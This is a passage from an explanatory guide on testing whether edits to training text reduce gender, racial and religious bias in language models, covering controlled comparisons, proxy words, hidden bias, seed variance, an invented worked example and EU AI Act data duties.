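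Görge and colleagues point out that several earlier studies compared their models only with the original, before fine-tuning, so they could have mistaken the effect of fine-tuning for that of debiasing. A control can also show whether editing the text hurt performance. The largest model lost 5 to 6 points on HellaSwag after training on edited text, but the control lost 6.4, so the editing did not cause the loss.

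The team's own test did detect an effect. Each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 100 times for each of 20 occupations, and the team calculated the imbalance score DR from the gender terms. With two groups, DR is how far each group's share is from one half, so the scores convert directly into the female share of gender terms.

| Model | Jobs stereotyped as female: control → neutral terms → checked swaps | Jobs stereotyped as male: control → neutral terms → checked swaps |
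|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85% → 86% → 95% | 29% → 46% → 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72% → 66% → 87% | 19% → 22% → 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 55% → 74% | 20% → 23% → 47% |

In the 8B model, the gap between the two kinds of job shrank from 40 percentage points in the control to 32 with neutral terms and 27 with checked swaps. It also shrank in the two smaller models. But the swaps made the model associate stereotypically female jobs even more strongly with women, probably because the program only replaced male terms with female ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the agreement across three models is better evidence than the result from any one model.

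Görge and colleagues recommend comparing three models: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on the original text, and one fine-tuned on the edited text. A team that pretrains from scratch has no existing model to use as the first, so it needs only the other two.

### Score the groups the edit did not target

Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested whether reducing stereotypes about one group affects others. They edited a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia in three ways:

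- **Removing stereotypes:** deleting the sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping one group.
- **Removing mentions:** deleting every sentence that mentioned the group.
- **Swapping:** exchanging references to groups within gender, race or religion. A language model made the swaps for race and religion, and at least two of three experts approved 96 of 100 samples.

The first two edits targeted women, men, Black people, white people, Christians or Muslims. The team used the edited text, either all of Wikipedia or 5% of it, to pretrain models from scratch and to train existing ones further. The models were TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). GPT-2 failed to learn when pretrained on 5% of the text, which left seven complete settings.

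The table shows StereoSet stereotype scores for TinyBERT after pretraining on all of Wikipedia with stereotypes about one group removed. Bold marks the targeted group.

| Group scored | Released model | Women targeted | Men | Black people | White people | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5 | **50.0** | 51.9 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Men | 51.8 | 50.6 | **49.6** | 49.1 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 51.8 |
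| Black people | 53.2 | 53.6 | 56.5 | **51.4** | 52.2 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| White people | 53.4 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 53.4 | **53.1** | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Christians | 60.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 51.6 | 56.5 | **57.7** | 56.5 |
| Muslims | 64.3 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.4 | **61.1** |

Across all seven settings, removing stereotypes moved the targeted score closer to 50 in 41 of 42 cases and left it unchanged in the other. Some of these changes were tiny, the smallest being 0.02 points, but chance would hardly ever move so many scores in the same direction.

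The scores for other groups followed no clear pattern. In the published tables for this edit, 120 of 210 scores moved closer to 50, 81 moved further away and 9 stayed the same. For example, removing stereotypes about men raised TinyBERT's score for women, but only from 51.5 to 51.9. Across the seven settings, the score for women moved further from 50 in four, by at most 0.81 points, and closer in three. The same edit raised the score for Black people by 3.3 points in one setting, but moved it closer to 50 in four of the other six.

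The other two edits sometimes failed to reduce even the bias they targeted. Removing every mention of men took TinyBERT's score for men from 51.8 to 45.9, which is further from 50 in the opposite direction. Swapping religious groups before pretraining GPT-2 raised its score for Muslims from 56.0 to 59.2. Swapping gender terms, by contrast, lowered GPT-2's scores for all six groups.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that editing text for one group can harm others in ways that are hard to predict. Their results justify testing every group, but they are weaker evidence that the edits caused the harm, because the team used a single seed and did no significance tests. Earlier comparisons of Pythia models showed that the seed alone can change an overall StereoSet score by a couple of points, and scores for single groups are based on fewer items. The published tables also list identical values for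 all nine scores under two different edits concerning Muslims, which suggests a copying error.

Another weakness of the comparison in the table above is that its baseline is the released TinyBERT, not a model the team pretrained on unedited text. On CrowS-Pairs, the released model scored 46.7 for religion, while all six models trained with stereotypes removed scored between 60.0 and 62.9. The scores were similar whether the edits targeted women, Black people or Muslims, so the likelier cause of the difference from the released model is something the new training runs have in common. A control model pretrained the same way on unedited text would show whether the edits matter at all.

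Zheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B further on Wikipedia text with mentions of women removed. The model's score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3, and its scores for men, white people and Muslims fell too. The scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. This shows that the pattern can occur in a larger model, but the result comes from one run with one edit to the training data.

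The team could not find the side effects by examining the models' internal representations, because their estimates of how much each input word influenced those representations hardly changed even when stereotype scores did. For now, a developer has to score each group directly. If the score worsens for a group the edit did not target, it is sensible to repeat the runs with new seeds before dismissing the change or rejecting the edit.

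### Look for words that still reveal the group

A proxy is a word that reveals a person's group after an edit has removed the group terms. "The chairwoman thanked her husband" might become "The chairperson thanked their husband", but "husband" still suggests a woman. A model can therefore learn much the same associations from the edited text.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, searched for proxies with a normalised version of PMI:

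nPMI(w, g) = PMI(w, g) / −log P(w, g)

Normalised PMI (nPMI) is 1 if the word and the group term always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they never occur together. Suppose 400 of 1,000 biographies are about women, and "yoga" appears in 40 biographies, 36 of them about women. Its PMI is log [0.036 / (0.04 × 0.4)] = 0.81, and dividing by −log 0.036 = 3.32 gives an nPMI of 0.24. A word that occurs only once, in a woman's biography, has a higher PMI of 0.92 but an nPMI of only 0.13. Normalising therefore keeps some chance findings off the list, although Panda and colleagues warn that rare words can still distort the results.

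Steed and colleagues had found that removing group terms from the training data barely reduced the bias of a pretrained classifier. Panda and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model can infer a missing group term from the words around it, which act as proxies. They tested this in a toxic-comment classifier built on BERT. They masked the group terms, then also masked every word whose normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) with any group term exceeded a threshold. The table gives averages over five runs on artificial sentences about 50 groups. A false alarm is a harmless sentence that the classifier labels as toxic.

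| Words masked in the training comments | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 95.9% |
| Group terms | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.7% | 96.0% |
| Group terms and proxies | 1.8% | 96.6% |

Masking only the group terms didn't help, and neither did masking random words, so the choice of proxies seems to explain the improvement. On real comments, masking proxies as well reduced false alarms from 3.6% to 1.7%. In a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, masking gender words alone achieved most of the benefit. It reduced the typical gap between men and women in correct classifications from 14.5 to 10.3 percentage points. Masking proxies reduced the gap to 8.8 points but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

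These results do not justify deleting proxies from a pretraining corpus. One of the strongest proxies for "Muslim" was "Islam", a word that a language model needs. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that removing proxies may do more harm outside classification. A developer can still use the list of proxies to check what an edit left behind. A more direct test is to train a simple classifier to predict the original gender from the edited passages. If its accuracy is 85% before the edit and 83% after, the edit has removed almost none of the information about gender.

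### Test for hidden bias in later tasks

A mitigation can also lower a score without removing the association behind it. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to separate the vectors that BERT and ALBERT compute for words such as "she" and "woman" from those for words such as "he" and "man". They then gave it the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gender terms. If the classifier labels "nurse" as female, the model still links the word to women. To estimate the result expected by chance, they divided the stereotyped words into random groups 100 times.

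One study tested three methods: further pretraining on text that included gender-swapped copies, training the vectors of stereotyped words to be unrelated to those of gender words, and subtracting a gender direction from the finished vectors. The models kept significant gender information after mitigation. Standard bias measures also contradicted each other. The second method greatly improved BERT's score on a sentence version of WEAT but worsened a score based on pronoun probabilities, while subtracting a gender direction did the opposite.

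Tokpo and colleagues attribute part of this to how the methods work. Subtracting the gender direction changes the model's output for "he" and "she", which is what the pronoun score measures, so a good score is weak evidence about how the model treats "nurse". At least one test should therefore measure something that the mitigation did not directly change. For neutral replacement, such a test should cover words outside the replacement list and contexts in which pronouns are not the only evidence.

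The team also fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies and to recognise toxic comments. No method used alone consistently reduced unfair errors. A developer can run the same kind of test by fine-tuning the control and the edited model on the same data for a task they are meant to do, then comparing their error rates for each group. If the two models have the same rates, the mitigation lowered the stereotype score but did not reduce unfair errors in that task.

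### Repeat the runs and check what the edit cost

Repeating both runs with different seeds separates the effect of the edit from that of the seed. For the small Pythia models described earlier, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs between two single runs. Averaging n runs of each version divides this margin by √n, so three runs of each reduce it to about 2.0 points and five to about 1.5. These figures assume the spread between seeds is already known. A team that estimates it from a few runs of its own needs a wider margin. More seeds do not correct for the limited number of benchmark items, so a paired test on the items is still necessary.

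If a team can't afford ten pretraining runs of the full model, it can train a small model several times and the full model once on each version of the text. The repeated runs show how stable the effect is in the small model, but not whether it persists in the full one.

Tests of general ability should include reading comprehension, factual questions and prediction of ordinary unedited text, because a model trained on few examples of "she" may do badly on text that uses it often. If the edit removed abuse, the team should also test whether the model can still recognise abuse.

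To check fidelity, readers compare original and edited passages using the narrow questions described earlier. A random sample may contain few passages about smaller groups, so drawing a fixed number of passages for each group helps show whether the edit damages text about some people more than others.

### A better score and a rejected edit

The numbers below are invented. A team pretrains a model on text rewritten with neutral nouns and pronouns and a control on the original text, using the same five seeds for each. The margin is the largest difference that chance would usually produce. The team set the limits before training.

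| Measure | Control | Edited | Margin | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 59.0 | 54.0 | 1.5 | Must fall by at least 2 |
| Women among secretaries in stories | 88% | 87% | 3 | Gap between the two jobs must shrink by at least 10 points |
| Women among mechanics in stories | 9% | 10% | 3 | (same) |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 57.0 | 61.5 | 3.0 | May not rise by more than 3 |
| Language modelling score | 88.0 | 84.5 | 0.8 | May not fall by more than 1 |
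| Meaning changed or unclear, passages about women | – | 42 of 300 | – | At most 2% |
| Meaning changed or unclear, passages about men | – | 15 of 300 | – | At most 2% |

The gender score improved by five points, more than three times the margin of error, so the edit has almost certainly changed how the model scores those sentences.

Part of the improvement may come from weaker language ability. A model that guesses scores 50 on language modelling, so the control is 38 points above guessing and the edited model is 34.5 points above, a loss of 9%. If the stereotype score, which started 9 points above 50, moved towards 50 by the same proportion, it would fall by 0.8 points. The other 4.2 points of the improvement would need a different explanation, such as the near absence of "he" and "she" from the training text.

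The team should still reject the edit. In the model's stories, the gap between secretaries and mechanics shrank only from 79 to 77 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, so users would see the same stereotypes. The religion score rose by more than the limit. The edit also damaged 14% of the passages about women and 5% of those about men, perhaps because the program often chose the wrong replacement for "her".

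Based on these results, the team could next try replacing nouns and leaving pronouns alone. This would avoid most of the unclear sentences and probably much of the loss in language ability. The team could check a new fidelity sample in a few days and retrain only if it passed.

### What to record

Someone who did not do the work should be able to repeat the comparison and disagree with the decision. That requires a record of:

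- the versions of the corpus, word lists, prompts and models used for editing, and how often each replacement occurred
- the original text of every changed passage, or a way to restore it
- the settings and seeds of every run, including failed ones
- the limits the team chose, with the date
- the result for each benchmark item, and each group's score in both models
- the sampled passages with the readers' judgements
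- the reason for accepting or rejecting the edit, and who decided

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates bias in training data mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. The European Commission's text of Article 10, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, requires developers of these systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

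Article 10 does not specify a bias score, set a threshold or require neutral wording. A developer therefore has to explain why a measure suits the system's purpose, and a controlled comparison supports that explanation much better than a lower benchmark score does. The requirement that data be as free of errors as possible is also a reason to check fidelity, since careless swaps and replacements add false statements.

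These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

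Developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have a narrower duty. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, they must document how they obtained, selected and cleaned their training data, and their "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The Annex does not set a level of bias that the model must meet. The rules for these models apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

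The amendment also makes some tests easier to run lawfully. To check whether a system makes more errors about Muslims or disabled people, a developer may need to know who belongs to those groups, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use it, with safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems and models.
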